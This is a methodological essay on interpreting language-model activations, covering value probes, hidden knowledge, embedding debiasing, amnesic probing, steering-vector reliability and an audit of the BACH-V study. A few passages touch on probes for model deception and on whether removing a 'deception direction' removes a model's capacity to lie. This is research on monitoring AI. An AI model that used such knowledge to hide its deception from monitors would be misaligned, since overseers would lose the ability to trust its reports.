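A model may express a value because a prompt tells it to or because training has made it likely to. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2026) extracted a separate direction for each case. They gave models about 26,000 questions from real conversations, once with no instructions and once with a prompt to prioritise a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into those that expressed the value and those that didn't. The researchers then took the difference between these two groups' average activations, separately for the replies without instructions (the "intrinsic" vector) and the replies with the prompt (the "prompted" vector).

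For the same value, the two vectors pointed in partly similar directions. The differences between them were also similar across the ten values, with an average cosine of 0.48. Han and colleagues attribute what these differences share to instruction-following. A probe trained on prompted examples may therefore detect instruction-following as well as the value, like the deception probes that may detect instructions to lie.

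The main test was a questionnaire that asks how much the model resembles various people, on a six-point scale. Adding the intrinsic vector to Qwen2.5-7B raised the score for the intended value by an average of 1.86 points in English, and adding the prompted vector raised it by 2.44. When Han and colleagues removed from each vector the part that pointed along the other, the increases fell to 0.23 for the intrinsic vector and 1.31 for the prompted one. The part unique to the intrinsic vector therefore had little effect on the questionnaire score.

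Han and colleagues had chosen the layer and strength of the vector partly by its effect on the same questionnaire, so these increases are probably somewhat inflated. Other tests provide more independent evidence. The vectors also worked on dilemmas between two values. GPT-4o-mini both judged that test and supplied the original labels, but they also checked the result with other judges. On MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games, a vector for power increased power-seeking and ethical violations, while one for benevolence reduced both.

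All of these tests involve steering, so they don't show whether a reading predicts what the model does without it. To test that, researchers could record the reading before the model responds to each of several hundred dilemmas and check whether it predicts the choice. They could also compare average readings with average choices across many versions of one model.

The choice of criterion matters here too. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) reports only a modest correspondence between answers to the same kind of questionnaire and choices in realistic scenarios, for both language models and people. Noise could explain some of the mismatch, but a direction that predicts questionnaire answers may still predict little else. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) uses a somewhat better criterion, asking models to rate actions in situations that involve a value without naming it, such as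 preparing a room for one's in-laws or suggesting a nearby assisted living home. Rating an action is still easier than taking it, so games or tasks with real consequences would be a stronger test.

### When the probe and the answer disagree

A probe sometimes gives the right answer when the model gives a wrong one, possibly because the model encodes knowledge that its answers don't reflect. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tested this with about 1,700 questions, such as who wrote a book or whom a person married. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and added the correct answer if it was missing. They measured how often a scoring method ranked a correct answer above a wrong one.

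A linear probe on the activations did better than any of the scores based on the models' output probabilities. The relative gap averaged 40%, and was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Under the study's definition, hidden knowledge exists only if the probe beats every possible score based on the model's outputs, and no study can test them all. The study compared the probe with the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model would call the answer true. The probe also had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples and these scores weren't. The 9% figure is easier to interpret alongside the number of different wrong answers per question, since a random score would rank the correct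 answer first in about 9% of questions if each had ten wrong answers.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, found a simpler explanation for a large disagreement between a probe and a model's answers. They asked Qwen3-0.6B whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe on its activations separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.96, even for types of argument absent from the probe's training data.

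Villuri and colleagues then looked at the model's own output scores for the two words:

margin = score for "yes" − score for "no"

The model answers "yes" whenever the margin is above zero. The margin was usually higher for valid conclusions, with an AUROC of 0.89, but it was above zero for valid and invalid conclusions alike. For instance, if valid conclusions have margins around 4 and invalid ones around 2, the model will always say "yes", although a threshold of 3 would separate them. Moving the threshold raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using the activations. Hidden knowledge could explain only the remaining difference between 0.89 and 0.96, which shrank to about 0.01 in models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

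Alternatively, the probe may have learned something else. When Villuri and colleagues removed the premises, so that nobody could tell whether a conclusion followed, a probe still reached 0.82. Much of its success came from the plausibility of the conclusion alone. They also had models write their own conclusions, which is closer to how most studies of hidden knowledge work. In that test, ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe did. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites similar findings, including one that much of the reported accuracy of such probes comes from superficial patterns in the questions.

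A few comparisons help to separate these explanations.

| Explanation | Result one would expect |
|---|---|
| The model's threshold is in the wrong place | The margin ranks answers nearly as well as the probe, and a new threshold corrects most errors |
| The model has knowledge that its answers don't express | The probe clearly beats both the margin and a classifier that sees only the text |
| The probe relies on a shortcut | A classifier that sees only the text does as well as the probe |

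*Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that even an accurate probe may fail to predict behaviour in new situations, because structure that the probe ignores can control that behaviour.

Disagreements between a probe and a model's answers are harder to settle when they are about values than when they are about facts. We can look up who wrote a book in a library catalogue, but we have no such record of a model's true values. If a probe detects a preference for security in a model that keeps advising people to take risks, the probe may only be responding to mentions of savings and stable jobs. Anyone who believes that the model has a hidden preference should name a situation in which it would affect the model's choices, such as one where the model handles the money itself, and test whether the probe predicts those choices better than the model's earlier advice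 does.

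## Removing or adding the direction

A probe can predict a model's choices from a direction that the model never uses. To find out whether a direction affects the output, researchers have to remove it from the vectors, or add more of it, and see whether the output changes. They first tried removal on word embeddings, hoping to get rid of bias.

### Subtracting the gender direction

Bolukbasi and colleagues wanted words such as "nurse" to be neutral. Let g be the gender direction, scaled to length 1. The part of a word's vector w that lies along g is (w · g)g. They subtracted this part and rescaled what was left to length 1:

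w′ = (w − (w · g)g) / |w − (w · g)g|

If g = (1, 0) and w = (0.6, 0.8), subtracting w's component along g leaves (0, 0.8), and rescaling to unit length gives (0, 1), whose cosine with g is zero. The method also adjusted pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather" so that every neutral word was equally close to both words in a pair. After these changes, the neutral words had a Direct Bias score of zero.

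In *Lipstick on a Pig*, Gonen and Goldberg (2019) tested whether debiasing had removed the gender information. They took the 500 words with the most female scores before debiasing and the 500 with the most male scores, excluding words such as "mother" that are gendered by definition. They clustered the debiased vectors for these words into two groups without using gender labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 of the 5,000 most gendered words and tested it on the other 4,000. Guessing would give 50% accuracy on either test.

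| Embedding | Clustering, before | Clustering, after | Classifier, before | Classifier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, gender direction removed | 99.9% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 88.9% |
| GN-GloVe | 100% | 85.6% | 98.7% | 96.5% |

GN-GloVe, an embedding by Zhao and colleagues, is trained to put gender information in the last number of each vector so that users can drop that number. Its "before" figures come from ordinary GloVe vectors trained on the same text.

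Both methods had changed each word's relation to "he" and "she" but had left most of its other relations alone. "Nurse" was no longer closer to female words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". Suppose "nurse" and "receptionist" each have a cosine of 0.3 with g and a cosine of 0.5 with each other. After the removal, their cosine is:

(0.5 − 0.3 × 0.3) / (1 − 0.3²) = 0.45

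Most words lose even less than this. For 327 occupations in the Google News embedding, the average absolute cosine with g was only 0.08. Removing a component of that size reduces a vector's squared length by less than 1%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues had described this problem as indirect bias. They found that "receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", presumably because "receptionist" and "softball" both have female associations. They estimated that the gender direction accounted for 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball", and 38% of that between "homemaker" and "softball". Removing the direction therefore weakens some indirect links, but they did not measure how much indirect bias remained across the vocabulary.

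The clustering result probably overstates how much of the remaining pattern is stereotype. The most female words included "bra" and "breastfeeding", and the most male words included "rookie" and "knee surgery". A program that separated family and clothing from sport would do well, and some of those words belong together for good reasons. A useful baseline would be to choose the most extreme words along an unrelated direction, such as formality, remove that direction and cluster the words again. If accuracy stayed above 90% there too, the original result would mainly reflect how little one direction contributes to word similarity.

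This objection doesn't matter for some uses. Gonen and Goldberg worried about a program that screens résumés and learns from indirect cues to prefer male candidates. The program can use any pattern that reveals gender, whatever produced it. A score of zero along the gender direction is therefore poor evidence that an embedding is safe to use for hiring.

### Neutral between which words?

Ethayarajh and colleagues call a word neutral between two others, such as "man" and "woman", if it has equal entries for them in the co-occurrence table. They proved that, given a set of word pairs, subtracting from any word's vector every direction spanned by the pairs' differences makes that word neutral between the two words in each pair.

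The proof uses two of the assumptions behind their criticism of WEAT: the vectors reproduce the table exactly, and each word's neighbour vector is λ times its ordinary vector. The difference between the two table entries is then:

w · (λ man − λ woman) = λ w · (man − woman)

After the subtraction, w is at right angles to "man" minus "woman", so the right-hand side is zero. Under the same assumptions, training on a text in which w was neutral between those words would also put w at right angles to their difference.

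The guarantee covers only the pairs in S. Suppose "man" minus "woman" is (1, 0), "policeman" minus "policewoman" is (0.8, 0.6), and a word's vector w is (0.5, 0.5). Removing the direction of the first difference from w leaves (0, 0.5), which is neutral between "man" and "woman". But its dot product with the second difference is 0.3, so it still leans towards "policeman". Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that this may be why Gonen and Goldberg could still group words by gender.

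Missing gendered pairs may explain some of the clustering, but not all of it. The theorem concerns a word's relation to gendered pairs, while the clustering test depends on how supposedly neutral words relate to one another. "Nurse" and "caregiver" would share many contexts even if the researcher had included every gendered pair in the language. Adding pairs step by step and repeating the clustering each time would show how much the missing pairs contribute.

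The standard procedure also doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Bolukbasi and colleagues subtracted one principal component instead of the whole space spanned by their ten pairs, and they first scaled the vectors to length 1, which discards information needed to reconstruct the table. The definition treats "queen" and "nurse" alike, so someone still has to decide which words should keep their gender.

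The same limits apply to a language model. If a researcher builds a deception direction from lies the model was instructed to tell, then removes it, a probe for that direction must perform at chance. This doesn't show that the model has lost the ability to deceive, or even that a probe built from sycophantic lies would fail.

### Information that BERT could do without

One response is to keep removing directions until no linear classifier can predict the property. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this with BERT in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property from the activations, removed the directions it used, and repeated this on what was left until the classifier did no more than about one percentage point better than always guessing the most common label. They then measured how well BERT could still predict words.

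Removing many directions damages a model even if they are unrelated to the property, so the control removed the same number of random directions. BERT's accuracy before any removal was about 94%.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Word prediction after removal | Word prediction after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
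| Detailed parts of speech | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could identify phrase boundaries with 83% to 85% accuracy, compared with about 59% for always guessing the most common label. Yet removing this information didn't make BERT's predictions worse. Removing part-of-speech information, however, hurt predictions far more than removing random directions did. The probes for the start of a phrase and for detailed parts of speech had similar accuracy, so probe accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

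Removing grammatical relations took out 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations, leaving only 30. Removing random dimensions was almost as damaging, so most of the fall to 7.1% isn't evidence about grammar. Without the random control, grammatical relations would look like the most important property.

Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had removed more than they intended, by giving the correct labels back to the damaged network and training its output layer to use them. For broad parts of speech, accuracy rose to 97.3%, above the original 94%, because the extra training and labels also raised the undamaged network's accuracy by three or four points. For grammatical relations, accuracy recovered only to 73.8%, so the removal had destroyed other information.

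The result for phrase boundaries comes from a fairly easy task, because BERT could see the word it had to predict. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, and its accuracy on that task was 57.7%. Removing phrase starts lowered it to 56.9%, compared with 57.5% for random removal, and removing phrase ends lowered it to 56.2%, compared with 57.3%. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries slightly when the word is hidden. A researcher who reports that a model doesn't use some information should say which task the model was doing.

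Information can also be unnecessary at one layer because earlier layers have already used it. Elazar and colleagues suggest this may explain their result for phrase boundaries, since they removed that information near the end of the network.

### Adding a vector and counting the failures

Adding a direction tests for an effect more directly, because the researcher can predict which way the output should move. In *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) counted how often it moved that way. The paper comes from the same project as Braun's thesis. They applied Panickssery and colleagues' method to Llama 2 7B, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. They built each vector from 250 questions and tested it on 500 others.

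For each test question, they measured how much steering changed the margin, defined here as the model's score for the intended answer minus its score for the other answer.

The average effect was positive for all seven kinds of prompt used to build vectors. But between 29% and 43% of test questions moved the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. For individual sets of questions, the share ranged from 3% to 50%.

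A vector unrelated to the behaviour should move about half the questions in each direction. The best vectors are clearly better than that, but those for the least steerable behaviours are not. The counts don't show how large the failures were, because a tiny movement in the wrong direction counts as much as a big one, and the margin can change without changing the answer.

The seven kinds of prompt also produced different directions. Some prompts already ended in an answer letter, as in the original method. Others began with an instruction or five worked examples and stopped before the answer. Vectors for the same behaviour had cosines between 0.07 and 0.86 across the kinds of prompt, but none worked clearly better than the rest. Vectors built with the same kind of prompt from different samples of 200 or more questions had cosines above 0.99, so small samples don't explain the disagreement.

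Different directions may have similar effects because they share a small component that produces most of the effect. If two vectors of equal length have a cosine of 0.25, each could consist of a common component half as long as the whole vector, plus a separate component at right angles to it. If the model's answers depended only on the common component, the vectors would steer equally well. A researcher could test this by steering with each separate component alone, as Han and colleagues did with their vectors for prompted and unprompted values. Alternatively, the two vectors may affect the answers through different mechanisms.

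Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions, and when positive and negative examples overlapped less along the steering direction. Before steering anything, researchers can easily check both properties in the training data for signs that it may work poorly.

### Directions with no effect on the output

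Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, make a more general argument that behaviour cannot single out one steering vector. For a small push αv, the change in the model's output scores is approximately:

change in output = α J v

J, the Jacobian, is a table of numbers that describes how strongly each output score responds to each dimension of the activation. Its null space is the set of vectors v₀ for which J v₀ = 0. Adding such a vector makes no difference to the output:

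J(v + v₀) = J v + J v₀ = J v

Suppose activations have three dimensions and the output depends only on the first two. The steering vectors (2, 1, 5) and (2, 1, −5) then have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is −0.67, so nobody could tell from the model's output which was the "real" vector for honesty.

The algebra is correct, but it requires J to have a null space. A language model has many more output scores than activation dimensions, often more than ten times as many, so every direction could in principle affect the output. J also changes with the text, so its null space would have to be the same for every prompt. Asking more varied questions helps only if their answers depend on directions that didn't affect the earlier answers.

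To estimate the size of the null space, Venkatesh and Kurapath looked at how activations varied across 200 prompts. They counted 57 to 63 active dimensions out of 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But with one activation per prompt, 200 prompts can vary in at most 199 dimensions, so at least 95% of Llama's dimensions would have looked inactive whatever the size of the null space. Pushing activations along a direction may also have a large effect even if they rarely vary along it. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they didn't check whether the inactive dimensions match the null space of J.

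### Testing the evidence for equivalent vectors

They then tried to show that different vectors steer equally well. For each of five traits, such as formality and truthfulness, they built a steering vector v from 50 pairs of prompts. They compared text steered with v against text steered with v plus a random vector at right angles to v. Classifiers scored the trait in each text, and Cohen's d measured the gap between the two sets of scores. The average d across traits and ten random vectors was 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. They counted a d below 0.2 as negligible.

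These values are about what chance would produce. With 100 independent texts in each group and no true difference, d has a standard error of about 0.14 and an average absolute value of about 0.11. The classifiers therefore detected hardly any difference between the two kinds of steered text.

But the added vectors had length 1, and Venkatesh and Kurapath don't give the length of v. If v also has length 1, adding such a vector turns it by 45 degrees. If v has length 10, it turns by less than 6 degrees and the cosine between the old and new vectors is 0.995, so similar results would be unsurprising.

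A tie between two steered texts is informative only if the classifiers can tell steered text from unsteered text. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot classifier scores at several steering strengths and state that steering works, but they give no effect size for steered against unsteered text. If that effect were also about 0.1, the experiment would show only that the classifiers can't detect steering. Calculating the same d for v against no vector would supply the missing effect size.

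The same doubt affects their most striking result. They compared each steering vector with the direction in which the activations varied most. The cosines ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but d was never larger than about 0.25. For sentiment in Llama, the cosine was −0.54 and d was 0.19. This is consistent with the null-space argument, as the example with (2, 1, 5) shows. But two partly opposite vectors would also give similar results if neither affected the score much. Reversing one vector would help distinguish these explanations. If the vector really changes sentiment, its reverse should change sentiment the other way, and the results should no longer be similar.

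Another of their experiments compares the model's scores for every possible next word instead of using the classifiers. The table gives the distance between the unsteered and steered scores, then how far adding a random vector moved the steered scores. In this test, the random vector was as long as v.

| Trait | Llama: effect of steering | Llama: effect of the added vector | Qwen: effect of steering | Qwen: effect of the added vector |
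|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | 119 | 64 | 44 | 41 |
| Sentiment | 88 | 62 | 68 | 63 |
| Truthfulness | 206 | 121 | 113 | 118 |
| Politeness | 117 | 99 | 53 | 53 |
| Agreeableness | 120 | 85 | 76 | 65 |

If the random vectors lay in the null space, adding them would have almost no effect. In Qwen they moved the output about as far as steering did, and in Llama at least half as far. These distances can exaggerate the change in behaviour, because raising every word's score by the same amount changes the distance but not the probabilities. Even so, the random vectors clearly did not lie in the null space.

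Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same table as support for equivalence. They divide the effect of the added vector by the distance between text steered with v and text steered with a random vector alone, and get ratios from 0.47 to 0.73. They take values below 1 to mean that the added vectors are less disruptive than random ones. But if v and a random vector each shift the output by the same amount in unrelated directions, the distance between the two results is √2 times either shift, so the ratio is 1/√2, or 0.71. Qwen's ratios were between 0.67 and 0.73, which is what we would expect if the added vector changed the output as much as the steering vector did.

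Some classifier results also show differences. Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the vectors on prompts about the original topics, on new topics and in new genres. On the original topics, d reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness. They attribute this to greater variance in the classifier scores for those traits, but greater variance would make d smaller for the same gap.

### Comparing the vector with random ones

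Random directions are more useful as a control for steering itself. Adding any large vector to a model's activations may change what the model writes, so a steering vector has to do better than a random vector of the same length.

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) included such a control in their study of story writing, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*. They had models write long stories and used another language model to list the main events in each one. An event counted as social if it changed a relationship or a social position. They trained a probe to predict, from the activation at the end of one event, whether the next would be social. They then either added the probe's direction to OLMo-3.1-32B's activations or subtracted it at every step of a new story. The table gives the results for 100 stories per condition at the second-highest steering strength.

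| Condition | Share of events that were social | Change from no steering, in points | Difference from random vector, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 39.5% | – | +6.6 |
| Random vector added | 32.9% | −6.6 | – |
| Probe direction added | 56.6% | +17.1 | +23.7 |
| Probe direction subtracted | 15.1% | −24.4 | −17.8 |

The random vector lowered the share of social events by 6.6 points, so about a quarter of the apparent effect of subtracting the probe direction might come simply from disturbing the model. Measured against this control, the effect of adding the direction looks larger. In both cases the probe direction did much better than the random vector. It also moved the stories in opposite directions when Jung and colleagues reversed its sign, which damage to the model alone would be unlikely to do.

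However, the study used only one random vector, whose effect may not be typical. With one vector, the smallest possible p-value for the claim that the probe direction is unusual is 0.5, by the formula for comparing a trained network with random ones. The study's much smaller p-values describe variation between stories, not between directions.

Xu (2026), in *From Geometry to Behavior*, found no effect from random vectors in a different task. Xu built a steering vector that makes models explain things by analogy, and a language model rated the explanations from 1 to 5 for their analogies, fluency and relevance. For Gemma-2-9B, the combined score was 3.22 without steering, about the same with random vectors of the same length, and 3.94 with the analogy vector. Asking for an analogy instead of steering gave 4.54. Human raters scored only the analogies, in a smaller sample from three models.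 Their ratings averaged 1.32 without steering and 3.16 with it, so the effect wasn't due only to the automatic judge.

Random vectors had different effects in the two studies, so researchers can't assume that they do nothing. They are also a fairly weak control, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and a vector built from real texts will probably lie in the directions that vary most. A stricter control would use steering vectors for unrelated concepts, built in the same way and scaled to the same length. Another would swap the positive and negative labels at random within each pair before averaging, then rescale the result.

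### When steering fails

Jung and colleagues also tried to steer Gemma 4 31B, whose activations predicted the next social event about as well as OLMo's. Low strengths had no clear effect. At a higher strength, adding the direction and subtracting it each reduced the share of social events by about 12 to 14 points. Most of those stories had degenerated, with 22 of 30 flagged after addition and 29 of 30 after subtraction. A researcher who had tested only subtraction might have reported successful steering.

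*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) offers one reason why readable information may resist steering. Billa applied each model's final output layer to activations from earlier layers and counted how often the top word was the right answer. Across 24 pairs of concepts, this accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in each of five models. Steering tended to work better when the output layer could already turn the earlier activations into the right word.

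In Gemma 2 2B, this direct readout was never correct before layer 18 on sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday". With a small neural network inserted before the output layer, the readout was correct 91% of the time at layer 5. Steering at the middle layer had no useful effect. The information may have been present many layers before adding a vector could change the answer. However, the small network may have computed some of the answers itself, a problem Hewitt and Liang warned about with probes.

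A failed attempt at steering is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't represent a concept, because the layer, the strength or the form of the vector may be wrong. Billa measured the probability of a single next word, so alignment with the output layer may matter less for broader properties, such as how honest a whole conversation is.

### A causal effect without a unique meaning

Outperforming a good set of controls shows that adding a steering vector at a given layer and strength causes the change. It doesn't show that the model relies on the same direction without steering, because adding the vector may take activations outside their normal range. Removing the direction from ordinary activations is a better test of whether the model relies on it.

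The effect of adding a vector doesn't establish what the vector means either, and this is true regardless of the disputed experiments of Venkatesh and Kurapath. Suppose a researcher measures only the average formality of a model's replies. Adding a small vector v changes that average by approximately t · v, where t describes how formality responds to each dimension of the activation. Any two vectors with the same dot product with t therefore have the same effect on the average. With 4,096 dimensions, a researcher could add any of 4,095 independent directions to v without changing the measured formality, even if J has no null space.

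Measuring more outcomes narrows the possibilities, because vectors with the same effect on formality may differ in their effects on politeness or accuracy. In the story experiment, adding the social direction also reduced the share of events that changed a character's thoughts or feelings, by 7 percentage points, and the share that changed the outside world, by 10. An event could belong to several categories, so a rise in one didn't require the others to fall. The label "social" therefore describes only part of the direction's effect.

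The vector may also contain a component that simply favours one word. Xu found that the direction for the word "Imagine" made up about 10% of the analogy vector's length, and at high strengths this component made the model's text collapse. After Xu removed it, the remaining vector still produced analogies, which is better evidence for the name "analogy vector" than the original result. A name can also stop fitting when the questions change, as happened with the "correctness" vector, which favoured whichever answer was already more probable.

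A researcher could report that adding an "honesty" vector raised the share of truthful answers from 60% to 75%, while adding any of 20 control vectors of the same length changed it by at most 4 points. That would be good evidence of a causal effect. To justify the name, the researcher would also need to show that the vector shifts the model towards the truth even when a lie is more probable, and that it doesn't simply make the model blunter or more cautious.

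## A worked audit of a claim about a model's values

*BACH-V* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) claims that six open language models contain structured representations of ten human values, and that these representations connect abstract ideas with concrete decisions. It is a good test case because it uses both probes and steering. It also prints most of its prompts, many of its scores and dozens of examples, so readers can check much of it.

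### How the study worked

The values are patriotism, equality, integrity, cooperation, individualism, discipline, curiosity, courage, satiety and rest. For each value, GPT-4o wrote 400 sentences about it and 400 unrelated sentences. For example, one sentence on patriotism is about its power to unite diverse people, and one unrelated sentence describes a breeze carrying the scent of wildflowers through a park.

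A language model then explained each sentence in up to 80 words, and these 800 explanations were the data for the probes. According to the main text, GPT-4o wrote them, but according to an appendix, each of the six models wrote its own. The appendix includes one by Qwen3-8B.

GPT-4o also labelled the data. It scored every word from 0 to 6 by how much the word, in its context, brought the value to mind. In Qwen3-8B's explanation, "patriotism" scored 6, "nation" 4 and "loyalty" 3. For each value and layer, the researchers trained a linear probe to predict these scores from the activations, with negative predictions set to zero:

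score = max(0, w · h + b)

They trained on 720 explanations and used the other 80 to choose the layer whose predictions correlated best with GPT-4o's labels. A text's score is the average over all its words and word fragments.

They tested the probes on three kinds of text. The abstract texts were the held-out explanations. The event texts were 80 to 170 short passages per value, from GPT-4o, Wikipedia, Quora and CNN. The decision texts were the models' own analyses of situations, written from the viewpoint of a given value.

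To steer the model, they added a multiple of the probe's weights to its activations while it read a text. They then asked it whether an abstract text or event was related to the value, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "unknown". For decisions, the model chose between two actions or judged whether a reply in a conversation was reasonable.

### What it found

The main comparison is between matched and mismatched probes. On texts about equality, for example, the equality probe should score higher than the other nine. The table gives the matched probe's lead over the highest-scoring mismatched probe, as a percentage of the matched probe's score, averaged over the ten values.

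| Model | Abstract texts | Events | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 23% | 22% |
| Qwen3-8B | 23% | 32% | 30% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 24% | 21% | 22% |
| Llama 3 8B | 21% | 20% | 25% |
| Mistral 7B | 29% | 23% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 30% | 25% | 22% |

In all 180 combinations of model, value and test, the matched probe had the highest average score of the ten probes. By chance, this would happen in about 18. Comparing the ten values with one another is a much harder test than comparing value texts with wildflower texts, because a probe that only detected abstract or moral language would score highly on all ten values. The matched probes' leads are also about as large on events as on abstract texts, although the probes were not trained on any stories.

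Steering changed the models' answers about events and decisions. Without steering, the average probability of the value-related answer was around 50%. It rose when the researchers added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. In one story, a baker whose son is in the army adds an extra bun to soldiers' orders. Qwen3-8B initially answered that the extra bun was unrelated to patriotism, but with the patriotism vector added, it answered that the two were related.

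The average for the abstract texts stayed near 50% at every strength. Zhang, Kang and colleagues suggest that abstract values are "stable anchors" inside the models, while concrete judgements can change.

### A test that could hardly show a change

The difference between abstract and concrete judgements probably comes from the test. The abstract texts mostly either discuss the value openly or have nothing to do with it, so the models were nearly certain of their answers before steering, as Zhang, Kang and colleagues mention. They had deleted texts with near-certain answers from the events and decisions, but kept them among the abstract texts.

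A near-certain answer is hard to move. Under simplifying assumptions, *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) derives the effect of adding m times a concept's direction, where p is the probability of an answer and a is a constant:

log[p / (1 − p)] after steering = log[p / (1 − p)] before steering + a · m

*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) reaches a similar result for a simplified model in which steering multiplies each word's probability by an exponential factor and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

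Suppose steering adds 1 to the left-hand side. The probability of an event then rises from 0.50 to 0.73. For two abstract texts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the probabilities rise to 0.996 and 0.027, so their average goes from 0.50 to 0.51. The same steering raises the average by 23 percentage points in one test and 1 in the other, even though the model stores abstract and concrete ideas in the same way.

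The vector's strength may also have differed. The appendix lists a scaling factor for every value and model in the event and decision tests, but none for the abstract test. To support the "anchor" interpretation, the researchers would need to test abstract texts with borderline answers, using the same steering strength as for the events.

### One model as writer and labeller

The instructions to GPT-4o required the value's name in every relevant sentence. A probe for equality could therefore learn to detect the word "equality" and closely related words. Comparing matched and mismatched probes doesn't rule this out, because each value has its own name.

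The events are a better test, since a story can be about courage without naming it. But the prompt for the stories didn't ban the word "courage", and it appears in two of the ten printed examples. One is about a scientist whose work was "sustained not by courage" but by ego. Repeating the test on stories that never name the value would take little effort.

When one model writes the texts and also labels them, its mistakes can appear in both. If GPT-4o tends to write about patriotism as unity and seldom as hostility to foreigners, the probe will learn that version. Testing on held-out texts won't reveal the problem, because they share the same slant. Good agreement with the labels would then show only that the probe has learned patriotism as GPT-4o portrays it.

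Zhang, Kang and colleagues partly addressed this by having GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the events. For matching values, the ratings correlated with the probe scores at 0.49 to 0.93 across four of the six models. This makes it unlikely that the probes reflect a quirk of GPT-4o alone. However, the raters are also language models, and the study reports no ratings by people.

Using human-written texts can introduce a different confound. *Steering Geometry* (2026) takes most of its value-aligned answers from a dataset that people annotated, but a language model wrote the neutral answers, so the resulting directions may partly separate human writing from machine writing. Unlike *BACH-V*, the study checks its directions by extracting each one again from 200 new examples per value, and once more from paraphrased examples.

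### Reading the scores in both directions

*BACH-V* reports the average score of every probe on every set of texts, so readers can see when the matching probe leads by only a little. For Qwen3-8B, abstract texts about equality scored 0.34 on the equality probe, 0.32 on the cooperation probe and 0.30 on the integrity probe. The equality probe leads by only 6%, compared with 42% for satiety.

The matrices also show that each probe usually scores texts about its own value higher than other texts (in 167 of 180 cases), which the summary figures leave out. The worst results are for Qwen3-4B on events, where five of the ten probes scored integrity stories above stories about their own value. The equality probe, for example, averaged 0.23 on integrity stories and 0.21 on equality stories, so using it to search a collection for texts about equality would turn up many about integrity.

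The researchers chose layers and ran the abstract test on the same 80 explanations per value, so the abstract scores are probably a little too high. But they chose layers by agreement with GPT-4o's labels, not by the lead over other probes. They didn't use the events and decisions to choose layers, and the leads on those texts are similar. If overfitting had produced the lead on the abstract test, the lead should have shrunk on new texts.

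### The baselines that are missing

Neither the main text nor the appendices report random directions, untrained networks or repeated training runs. These omissions aren't equally serious.

A comparison with random directions would add little to the probing results, since random directions would be very unlikely to put the matched probe first 180 times. Repeated runs would add somewhat more, though a lucky seed is unlikely to explain the same pattern in six models. A comparison with an untrained network, which Reblitz-Richardson used as a baseline for the moral-foundations probes, could change how we interpret the abstract test in particular, because a probe could still find the word "equality" in the untrained network's activations.

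A simple word-based classifier would be the most useful addition. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) compared its probes with classifiers that used only prompt length or special tokens, and with statistically matched random probes. The equivalent for *BACH-V* would score each story by how many words it shares with the training texts on each value. If this classifier also identified the right value nearly every time, the activations would add little to the argument.

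A probe can have high accuracy but gain little over such a baseline. In *GYROval* (2026), a probe on Gemma 2 9B classified 96.7% of 60 items correctly on a cultural scale from obedience to emancipation. Always guessing the more common label would have scored 90%, so the probe got only four more items right. On a second scale, from sacred to secular values, the probe scored 93.3% against a baseline of 63.3%, a gain of 18 items.

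### Mentioning a value and holding it

A newspaper article can discuss equality without supporting it, and a reader can recognise the topic without agreeing with the article. So a high score on an equality probe could mean at least three things: the text is about equality, the text supports equality, or the model prioritises equality when it makes a choice.

GPT-4o's labels record only how strongly a word brings the value to mind, so "equality" would probably score 6 even in a speech against equality. The outside raters judged much the same thing. Nothing in such labels would train a probe to distinguish support for the value from opposition to it.

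The steering examples also fit this reading. In one, a critic praises a mediocre book to gain early access to future releases. With the integrity vector added, Qwen3-8B changed its answer from "no" to "yes", explaining that the review could be seen as compromising integrity. The vector made the model more likely to detect the topic in a story about someone who lacked the value.

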